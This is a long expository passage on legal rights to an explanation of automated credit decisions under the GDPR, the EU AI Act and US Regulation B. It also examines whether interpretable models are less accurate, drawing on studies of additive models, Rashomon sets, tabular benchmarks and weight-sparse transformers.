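*European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) interprets the GDPR as letting people demand an explanation of an automated decision about them. It also assumes that an algorithm can be explained only if people can understand the trained model, which would make a right to an explanation in effect a demand for interpretable models.

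Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, and argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the first. The right to have a decision explained appeared only in a recital, and legislators had dropped it from the binding text during drafting. Article 15 refers to "the logic involved", as do Articles 13 and 14, which cover the notices organisations give when they obtain someone's data. Those notices usually come before any decision, so there the words could only refer to the system in general, and presumably they meant the same in Article 15.

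But people can make an Article 15 request after a decision, when there is something specific to explain. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. The applicant in our example would learn little of use from hearing that the lender's network takes income and debt as inputs.

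### Who makes the decision?

Even a generous reading of Article 15 could help only if someone had made an automated decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

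In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be unable to find out from either company how the score came about. The lender would not have that information, and the credit agency, which did, would have no duty to give it to her. The ruling therefore put that duty on the agency.

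A company may still use such scores in credit decisions if it relies on one of the exceptions in Article 22, but it then has to provide the safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) therefore oversimplified the ruling by describing it as prohibiting businesses from giving the scores "a determining role" in those decisions. The ruling didn't say what an explanation has to contain.

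### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found, through an automated assessment, that she couldn't be relied on to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more.

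The agency had told CK a score and said that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the score was calculated. The decision became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done its duty, although the agency had given CK nothing further. CK then sued the city.

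The Vienna court hearing this case had to decide exactly what the agency must hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points

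The expert also wanted CK to see scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency told her. She had good reason to check, because the score she had received indicated very good credit, but according to the assessment behind the refusal she could not pay ten euros a month.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case against the agency. She still had to return to the Vienna court, because the CJEU interprets EU law but leaves national courts to decide the dispute. Edwards and Veale had warned that individual rights leave too much work to the person harmed, and CK's case is a good example.

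### What the explanation has to contain

The CJEU began by comparing the wording in different languages. Where the English text has "meaningful" information, the Dutch and Portuguese versions have words for "useful", the Romanian has one for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish have words closer to "significant". The judges decided that these meanings complement each other. For "logic", the Czech version has a word for "procedure" and the Polish has one for "principles". The ruling included both, so a person can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result.

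The judges then considered the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). They reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them. Citing recital 71 in support, they concluded that the article provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. They agreed with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but not that this limits Article 15 to general information.

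To satisfy this right, the company has to find a simple way of telling the applicant about the criteria behind the decision, and the applicant must be able to understand which of their data it used. The company can't refuse because its system is too complicated to explain. Sending an algorithm, another complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because none of these is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The lender that printed out its network's weights would therefore fail, even though Erasmus and colleagues would say that it had explained the refusal.

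For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, for the GDPR. The lender in the earlier example could tell the refused applicant that either normal debt or a normal income would have been enough for approval.

Commentators have read this suggestion differently. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, presents it as something every explanation must include, but the judges said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from a Swiss centre for banking law, more cautiously calls it a good method. If counterfactuals are compulsory, a company can never comply by sending only a list of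 the main factors, whereas a court might accept that list if they are optional.

It is similarly unclear how much a person must be told about how each fact was used. The judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it isn't binding. The phrase "procedure and principles" suggests that people must get some account of how their data were used, though not necessarily the weights.

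Dun & Bradstreet could not override CK's right by claiming a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

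The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies less than two weeks after the ruling. It said that a general description of scoring methods would probably not be enough, and that an answer must address the individual's case. It also warned that it would apply the ruling immediately and that companies could face fines. This does much to answer the complaint that nobody could tell when a company had broken such a rule, because a credit agency that sends every applicant the same paragraph is now probably breaking it.

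### Nobody has settled how to check it

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of fidelity, so an account that matches the network's outputs isn't enough if it describes a procedure nobody applied. The company must also explain what caused the decision, not just justify it. A lender can't cite missed payments, for example, if its network based the decision on the postcode.

But an applicant usually can't tell a true explanation from a false one. Someone told that normal debt would have raised their score to 0.7 can't run the network to check, and 0.7 would look just as convincing if the real figure were 0.4. The Vienna court saw this problem and asked whether people must be able to verify what a company tells them. It warned that the right would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information.

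The expert's list of other scores was one way to check a company's account of its scoring. Suppose a company says it uses the lender's old formula, score = 10 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments. If the list also gave the facts about each person, a single entry with an income of 30,000, two missed payments and a score other than 9 would prove the claim false. A long list with no such entry would be fairly good evidence that the claim was true.

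The CJEU considered the question about verification together with the questions about content, but its answer deals only with content. It observed that another part of Article 15 lets people check whether the personal data about them are correct. That would help CK if the agency had the wrong address for her, but not if it had misdescribed how it used the correct address. On the conflict between her good score and the refusal, the judges said she could get access to the profile the agency had actually used. They also said the agency had to explain any difference between the two results, which is useful, though the explanation would again come from the agency.

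The procedure for trade secrets may provide a better check. Data protection authorities can already demand any information they need for their work, so an authority that receives the secret formula could recalculate the score or test a counterfactual. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should check independently that the company's information was accurate, but the CJEU's reply mentions only weighing the interests in disclosure. The reply doesn't prevent an authority from testing the explanation or require it to do so.

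The judges also did not say how accurate an explanation must be. An exact counterfactual for one applicant is either true or false, but a straight line fitted by LIME is usually slightly wrong. A court that receives such an approximation will have to decide how much error is compatible with "actually applied". Courts will also have to decide whether a company may choose the counterfactual that suits it best. For example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant to reduce their debt without mentioning that the same network penalises their postcode.

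### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR covers automated decisions and decisions that draw strongly on an automated score. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for some uses of AI by imposing duties on *high-risk* systems, including those that Annex III lists by purpose. As Leaseurope reminded the leasing companies it represents (*New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

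Two articles of the Act concern explanations, and they apply to different parties. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, applies to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include details such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output.

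Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who considers that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers all the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

If a lender buys its neural network from a software company, the software company has to help the lender interpret the scores, and the lender has to answer the applicant.

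Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer reads the network's score, considers the whole file and then refuses the loan, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the lender still took it on the basis of the system's output. The applicant could ask what part the score played, which is a better question here than how the network works, because the officer may have ignored the score.

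The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. In an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, one commentator expects it to have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. In lending, it also overlaps with the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which gives consumers a right to a clear explanation when a lender assesses them by automated processing. Under the directive, national rules should apply from 20 November 2026.

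"Main elements" is also ambiguous and might mean the facts that counted against the applicant, the rules the lender followed, or both. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must let people challenge decisions effectively. Courts may well agree, since the CJEU interpreted the GDPR that way, and CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could guide them.

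### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Most duties for the systems in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date remained 2 August 2026, so Article 86 has formally applied since then.

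The duty to explain under Article 86 probably covers no credit-scoring system at the moment, however. The 2026 regulation also rewrote Article 111(2), on systems already in use. The Act now applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market "before the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Operators include deployers, who owe the explanation. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, every system a lender uses today was on the market before it, and none can have changed after it because the date is still in the future.

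This reading isn't certain. The phrase "the date of application of Chapter III" is ambiguous because parts of the chapter started to apply on other dates. The regulation's stated reasons for the change mostly concern sparing providers new certification, not people's right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems. If that date were right, a scoring system first sold in October 2026 might already be covered.

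Even then, a lender could argue that its system isn't yet legally high-risk, because most of Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, has been postponed. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't settle the matter, but its list of rules to be enforced from August 2026 omits Article 86. The list includes general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency rules such as the labelling of AI-generated content, and AI literacy.

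The better view is that Article 86 is in force but will apply to few or no systems until December 2027. After that it will cover new systems, and old ones once their design changes significantly. A private lender that keeps its 2026 network unchanged could remain outside it for years, though systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. For now, a refused applicant should rely on the GDPR.

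The GDPR may change too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated lending easier to defend, but it wouldn't repeal the right to information in Article 15. The 2026 regulation amended the AI Act but didn't change Article 22 of the GDPR. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide for businesses by the consultancy usd, the rest of the Commission's package is still going through the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

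### American refusal notices

Since the 1970s, the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision.

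Under Regulation B, a lender's reasons aren't specific enough if they state only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

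Like the CJEU, American regulators require the real reasons, not merely acceptable ones, but they require less detail. The notice can list "length of residence" without specifying whether the applicant had lived at their address for too long or not long enough, and it doesn't have to include what would have led to approval.

The commentary also describes ways to choose the main reasons from a score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The lender's old formula shows how the two comparisons can differ. Its pass mark is 20, and the refused applicant earns 30,000 and has missed two payments. Suppose the average income is 40,000 among all applicants and 28,000 among those who only just passed, and both groups have missed an average of 0.5 payments.

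| | Points for income | Points for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 15 | −16 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | −4 |
| Average of those who just passed | 14 | −4 |

The refused applicant scores 5 points lower on income and 12 points lower on missed payments than applicants overall, so the notice could give both reasons. Compared with applicants who just passed, they score lower only on missed payments. Either notice would be lawful, because regulators have approved more than one reference case. Shapley values also change with the choice of reference case. An applicant who compared notices from two lenders might wrongly conclude that only one of them considered income.

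The approved methods suit a model that adds up separate points for each factor. A neural network has no such points, so a lender has to use a method such as SHAP to produce them. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, said in a circular that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. The Bureau added in a footnote that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which might not be possible with less interpretable models.

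In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one. For example, if a lender's algorithm refused someone because of their profession, the lender shouldn't tell them that their income was insufficient. One argument for requiring the real reason is that it may embarrass the lender.

These circulars have weak legal standing. They explain how the Bureau interprets the law, and it can withdraw them much more easily than it can change a regulation. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would still apply to lenders with complex models if there were no guidance. Those lenders would have less warning of what a regulator or court might count as specific.

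### Concrete duties without interpretable models

A legal duty has to be more specific than "be interpretable", as the critics argued, but these laws are. They differ mainly in how much the recipient learns.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must provide | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company that makes the automated decision or the decisive score | The person affected, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied, in a form they can understand | A refusal to answer, a bare formula, or an account of a different procedure |
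| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Missing instructions, or output the deployer can't interpret |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No answer, or one that omits either |
| US Regulation B | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific main reasons | No reasons, vague ones, or reasons that weren't the real ones |

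Article 13 is the most abstract of the four, and the only one whose text depends on the word "interpret". It requires that the deployer be able to interpret the model's output, not its inner workings. This is closer to Broniatowski's driver, who needs to know that the warning light means a trip to the mechanic, than to Rudin's readable formula. The article identifies the deployer as the one who must understand the output, but a court would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

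The CJEU made the GDPR's demand more concrete without relying on a definition of interpretability. It reasoned that people need the information to contest decisions, and worked out from that purpose what the information must contain. Krishnan recommends the same order, with the goal settled before the concept. Under this approach, a readable model is neither necessary nor sufficient. A lender can keep a neural network if it gives the applicant a true and intelligible account of the decision. If the lender uses a long formula instead, sending the applicant that formula is not enough.

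Lenders still have a reason to choose simpler models. A company that can't work out what its network did has no lawful excuse in either the EU or the United States, and the harder a model is to understand, the harder it is for a lender to prove that its explanation is true. In its footnote, the Bureau warned directly about this problem of proof, and that is the one place where officials needed the idea of interpretability.

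So far, the law is clearer about what lenders must say than about how anyone will check whether it is true. An authority can tell from a letter that the explanation is missing, unintelligible or the same for everyone. It needs access to the model, and someone able to test it, to find out whether the explanation is false. The rules also leave open whether the lender should have used those reasons. An applicant who is accurately told that the age of their car counted against them would need some other law to object to its use.

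## Whether a model people can understand must be less accurate

European and American law both let a lender keep its neural network if it gives refused applicants a true account of the decision. The usual reason for keeping it is accuracy. Many people believe that a model people can understand will make more mistakes, such as approving bad loans or missing diagnoses.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated this belief with a well-known chart when it announced a programme on explainable AI. The chart shows performance falling as explainability rises across several kinds of model. Rudin points out that DARPA didn't plot any data and that neither axis has units. She also doubts that anyone could draw a fair version. It wouldn't be reasonable to conclude that readable models are less accurate by testing a decision-tree method from 1984 against a deep network from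 2018.

The lack of data doesn't make the belief false. But people who hold it may have any of three claims in mind:

- *Fit.* Restricting a model's form can never improve the best possible fit to the training data.
- *Accuracy.* Restricting a model's form makes its predictions worse on new cases.
- *Decisions.* Restricting a model's form leads to worse decisions by the people who use it.

The claim about fit is always true, but it doesn't imply either of the others.

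### Why a closer fit can mean worse predictions

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) leave interpretability undefined and suppose that all the models a training algorithm could produce have already been sorted into readable and unreadable ones, by whatever standard suits the task. The readable models are part of the full set, so none of them can fit the training data better than the best-fitting model overall.

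Accuracy on new cases is a different matter, because a flexible model can also fit the accidents in its training data. Dziugaite and colleagues divide the error into two parts:

error on new cases = best possible error for this kind of model + extra error from learning on a limited sample

They call these parts approximation error and estimation error. A restriction can't lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error, because fewer of the permitted models can match accidental patterns. Here is how this might work out for the lender, with invented numbers:

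| | Readable models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible error | 12% | 10% |
| Extra error with 1,000 training loans | 1% | 5% |
| Total with 1,000 training loans | 13% | 15% |
| Extra error with 100,000 training loans | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Total with 100,000 training loans | 12.1% | 10.5% |

With 1,000 loans to learn from, the lender makes fewer mistakes if it considers only readable models, even though an unrestricted model would fit those loans more closely. With 4,000 loans, the two options lead to the same number of mistakes, and with 100,000, considering only readable models leads to more.

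The extra error in the table shrinks with the square root of the number of loans. A standard guarantee has the same rate. It limits the extra error to roughly √(C ÷ m), where m is the number of training cases and C is the largest number of cases that models of this kind could classify perfectly whatever the right answers were. A more flexible kind of model has a larger C, so it needs more data to keep the same limit.

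Requiring a readable model can also reduce accuracy because good readable models are hard to find. Suppose the ideal lending rule approves anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three short lists. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form. But a fast algorithm can learn an equivalent rule written as one long list of requirements, each of which can be met in any of three ways. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 possible requirements. The lender could therefore end up with an accurate rule that nobody can read, even though a readable version exists.

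This analysis assumes that people decide which models are readable without looking at the training data. In practice they often judge the finished model, and Dziugaite and colleagues don't settle that case. But their main result doesn't depend on how anyone defines interpretability. Restricting the choice of models may raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the problem and the amount of data.

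### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, so that they could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

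The reason was the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death that Lipton uses as an example. Another method had learned this link as an explicit rule from the same kind of records. The link arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the project could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients. The researchers worried that a network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

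Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a more flexible readable model. It has the form

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f can be any curve, and a person can view it as a graph. Such a model is called additive because it adds up the separate contributions. The terms with two features capture interactions, and the training method kept the 10 most useful of 1,035 possible pairs. The whole model consists of 56 graphs. The team also tried this approach on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

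| Model | Readable? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single features | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Boosted trees are built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The best additive model beat them on pneumonia and nearly tied them on returns to hospital. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so it was roughly level with the additive model. The differences are small, but they count against the claim that readable models must be less accurate.

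The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. It rated patients as safer if they had chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on this work, the 1990s rules included nothing about chest pain or heart disease, but the researchers believe the network had learned both patterns. Nobody checked the network, so this is a guess, but it suggests the project's concerns about it were justified.

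Doctors can remove the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either change would probably make the model less accurate on the test records, which come from hospitals where patients with asthma did die less often, but it would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, which only needs to predict what will happen under normal care. An edit can therefore lower a model's accuracy on new cases and still improve the decisions based on it, which is also why London wants regulators to approve each model for a specific use.

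The repair depends on someone spotting the problem in the graph. That is realistic with 56 graphs, but the records for the second task had thousands of features. A doctor could read any one of the resulting graphs but couldn't take them all in. In Lipton's terms, such a model is decomposable but not simulatable.

Understanding a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that included cable accounts from as early as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The team improved its predictions much more by interpreting the results, finding false assumptions and errors in the data, and processing the data again. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit. Once the data are clean, though, a team could train a black box on them,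 so the example mainly supports using readable models during development. The most accurate models at the end of Rudin's project were still simple ones.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers an explanation for results like these. For many datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate. Researchers call the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one's the Rashomon set, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova and colleagues argue that a large set is likely to include a simple model.

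Imagine 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are almost as accurate as the best. Suppose that 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and that they are a random selection. The chance that none of the 526 is a good model is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues calculate how many simple models there must be to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best of them comes close to the best model of any kind:

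| Share of all models that are good | Simple models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

"Close" here means within the chosen margin, plus an allowance for chance that shrinks as the training data grow.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, good models must make up a large enough share of all the models considered, where "good" means accurate on all future cases, which nobody can observe. Second, the simple models must be well spread out among the complex ones. If the simple models all behave alike, they may all be bad, however many good complex models there are. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random selection, and prove a second result that doesn't assume they are. It requires every good complex model to have a simple one that behaves similarly, and similar models to have similar errors.

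Semenova and colleagues admit that most of these conditions are hard to check. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) pass on a practical test in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, which involves running several different algorithms on the data. If boosted trees, neural networks, random forests and logistic regression all do about equally well, there are probably many good models, and it is worth searching for a simple one. The test is less informative than it looks, because logistic regression is already fairly simple. If it does about as well as the others, the lender has a candidate for a simple model without using the theory. The theory is more useful for justifying a further search for a shorter model, such as a scorecard with whole-number points.

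The share of good models tends to be large in lending, health care and criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noisy outcomes in these fields. Whether someone repays a loan may depend on an illness or a divorce that hasn't happened yet, so two people with identical applications can have different outcomes. No model can predict this part of the result from the application, and a complex model fitted to it will only memorise chance events. Analysts who notice this will usually switch to simpler kinds of model, a larger share of which are good.

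### Recent comparisons on tables of data

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested both accuracy and understanding on two public policy problems. One task was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. On both tasks, the best black box was right 89% of the time and the best readable model 88%.

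The results looked different when the researchers allowed for limited resources. Schools could tutor only a quarter of the students, and assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the researchers measured the share of each model's top-ranked quarter that was correct. For students, this share was 77% for both kinds of model. For houses, it was 85% for boosted trees and 78% for the best readable model, a decision tree. With 5,400 inspections, the boosted trees would direct assessors to nearly 380 more of the right houses. A lender that compares only overall accuracy could miss a gap like this.

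The team then asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. They did about as well with black boxes as with readable models. This undermines the assumption, common to both sides, that people always understand a readable model better. But the black box in this part of the study was a random forest, and in the housing task, the quarter of houses it ranked highest was no more accurate a selection than the decision tree's. The study therefore doesn't show that people can understand the boosted trees, which were the models with an advantage in accuracy.

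Comparisons on tabular data have since become larger and more careful. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept only the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their standards. They compared 16 models, including linear models and the Explainable Boosting Machine, a later version of the additive model with pairs. Neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees when the researchers tuned the networks thoroughly and combined several versions. On small datasets, the best results came from pretrained models, which are trained on many other tables before being applied to a new one.

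The leading pretrained model is TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version that the company trained entirely on artificial tables. A lender gives it the records of past loans and a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training. It outperforms every other model on TabArena. On tables with up to a million rows, it beats boosted trees that had eight hours of tuning.

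TabArena ranks models by Elo scores, which reflect how often one model beats another. The strongest version of TabPFN-3 leads all models outside its own family by more than 200 points overall, which corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. On the largest datasets its lead is 420 points, or about 92%. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so Elo scores can show which model is likely to be more accurate but not how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing one that people can understand.

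*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tests these models on lending data. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost, a boosted-tree method and the strongest conventional one, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting default. It also did better on six of seven datasets for predicting how much a lender loses when a borrower defaults, though its margin varied considerably.

These results weaken one argument for readable models. Restricting a model's form should help most when data are scarce, because it prevents overfitting. But pretrained networks do especially well on small datasets. Pretraining on other tables seems to limit overfitting in a similar way, without making the networks readable. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, a lender can now use a flexible model and still get a low estimation error.

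TabPFN-3's final step in predicting a category is easy to follow. It gives each past case a weight and takes the weighted average of their outcomes. For a loan applicant, if past borrowers who defaulted have 60% of the weight, the basic estimate is a 60% chance of default. A lender could list the past borrowers with the most weight. But a network with 53 million parameters calculates which borrowers are similar to the applicant, and nobody can understand how it does so. The mammogram network that Rudin helped to build has the same limitation.

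TabArena also leaves out datasets in which conditions change over time. A lender that trains a model on boom years and uses it in a recession faces this problem, so a high rank on TabArena is weaker evidence that a model will do well in lending than in a stable task.

### Images and language

Readable models are much further behind in accuracy on images and text. A single pixel, unlike a missed payment, means nothing by itself, and no short formula over pixels can recognise a dog. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains here, and recommends building some readable parts into a network instead of replacing it.

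The formal analysis helps explain the difference. People agree about whether most photographs show a dog, so a flexible enough model can get nearly all of them right. When the best possible error is close to zero, the extra error from learning can shrink in proportion to C ÷ m rather than to the square root of C ÷ m. If C is 100 and there are 10,000 training cases, C ÷ m is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. Flexible models then need much less data to overcome their main disadvantage, and developers have enormous collections of images and text to train them on.

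Some researchers are trying to train language models whose internal parts are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that a team at OpenAI trained to write Python code. Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, normally use nearly all their weights. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights to zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each unit was connected to few others.

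The team tested these models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the model's performance at a set level. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with similar overall ability. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance. This second test checks for duplicate units, because removing the circuit would make little difference if a unit outside it could do the same job.

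One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network finds the marked position and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model produces. The full circuit has only nine connections.

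Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and the complete model did fail in this way. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

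These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get a much weaker model by choosing a sparse one.

Gao and colleagues measured prediction error and circuit size to plot the kind of trade-off that DARPA only sketched. When they removed more weights from a model of a given size, it became easier to understand but less capable. When they made the model larger but kept the same number of non-zero weights, it became both easier to understand and more capable. So the trade-off isn't fixed, but the team found it hard to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect models of this kind ever to match the most capable ones.

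Even the small models are only partly readable. The team studied three circuits closely, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, a concept was often still spread over several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can now explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, which they can't do for ordinary models.

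Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This could let developers keep the capable ordinary model and study the readable sparse one. But the sparse model would then be a second model explaining the first, which Rudin objects to, and someone would have to check that the two work alike.

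### Which tasks need the complex model

Rudin is largely right about tables in which the features are meaningful and the outcome depends heavily on things nobody recorded. In predicting arrests, for example, a list of three rules did as well as COMPAS. The hospital data also support this view, although the readable model there was a set of flexible curves rather than a short list. Developers who haven't tried a good readable model for such tasks have no basis for assuming they need a black box.

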